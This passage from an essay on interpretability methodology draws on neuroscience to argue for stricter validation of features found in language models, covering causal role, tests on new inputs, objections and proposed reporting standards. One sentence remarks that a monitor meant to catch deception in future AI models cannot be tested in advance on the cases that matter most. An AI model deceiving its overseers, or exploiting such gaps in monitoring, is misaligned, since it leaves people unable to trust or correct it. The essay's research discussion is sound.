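Even a feature that passes all of these tests may not do what its name suggests. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the region was relevant to singing but did not have the role the first result implied. Similarly, the review feature might represent a poor opinion of the film, or it might just make the model more likely to output the word "negative". If it represents an opinion, adding it should also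 lower the star rating the model predicts.

### New inputs

The last step tests whether the feature works outside the material used to find it. The researcher could try restaurant reviews, other languages, sarcasm, and complaints that contain no obviously negative words. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed on different kinds of text and model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

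New inputs should also separate variables that usually occur together. If most of the negative reviews in the original set were of horror films, the feature might detect horror rather than negative sentiment. Positive reviews of horror films and negative reviews of comedies would separate the two, as error trials separated the stimulus from the choice in animals.

### Objections and proposed standards

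One objection to this comparison is that brains and artificial networks are too different. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist describes a conference talk in which Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains. The writer agrees, but replies that the two differ fundamentally and that many neuroscientists specifically want to understand brains.

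This is a good reason not to treat a discovery about a language model as a discovery about the brain. It matters less for the checks, which mostly depend on the mathematics of the method. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes are essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method in brain imaging. Methods have also moved from artificial networks to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes using convolutional SAEs to separate dopamine neurons' responses into value and salience, and asks whether such components are the true ones.

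Poor data explains only part of the difficulty neuroscientists had. Researchers in the microprocessor study had a complete record of the chip's activity, and their methods still failed to recover the chip's organisation. Better access to artificial networks does make several of neuroscientists' precautions unnecessary, but it also raises the standard of evidence. Someone with a copy of a network can usually test a causal claim directly, while neuroscientists often have to rely on recordings alone.

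Pragmatists object that a method can be useful without finding the true features. As Joshi and colleagues describe this view, researchers should choose practical tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if the same internal structure also matters for the real goal. The pragmatists are right about a tool that people use only in the conditions where they tested it. Their argument is weaker for a monitor meant to catch deception in future models, because nobody can test it in advance on the cases that matter most.

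*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes more broadly that researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report their uncertainty and compare the result with controls. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which is sensible because many useful features are first noticed by chance.

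The paper also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. A probe or an SAE may be flexible enough that many solutions fit the same activations, and restricting the allowed solutions can help. Or the network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and telling them apart requires more varied interventions. Neither remedy always works. The paper cites a study of small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers kept only those that reproduced the behaviour with as few parts as possible. When this happens, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining circuits instead of picking one.
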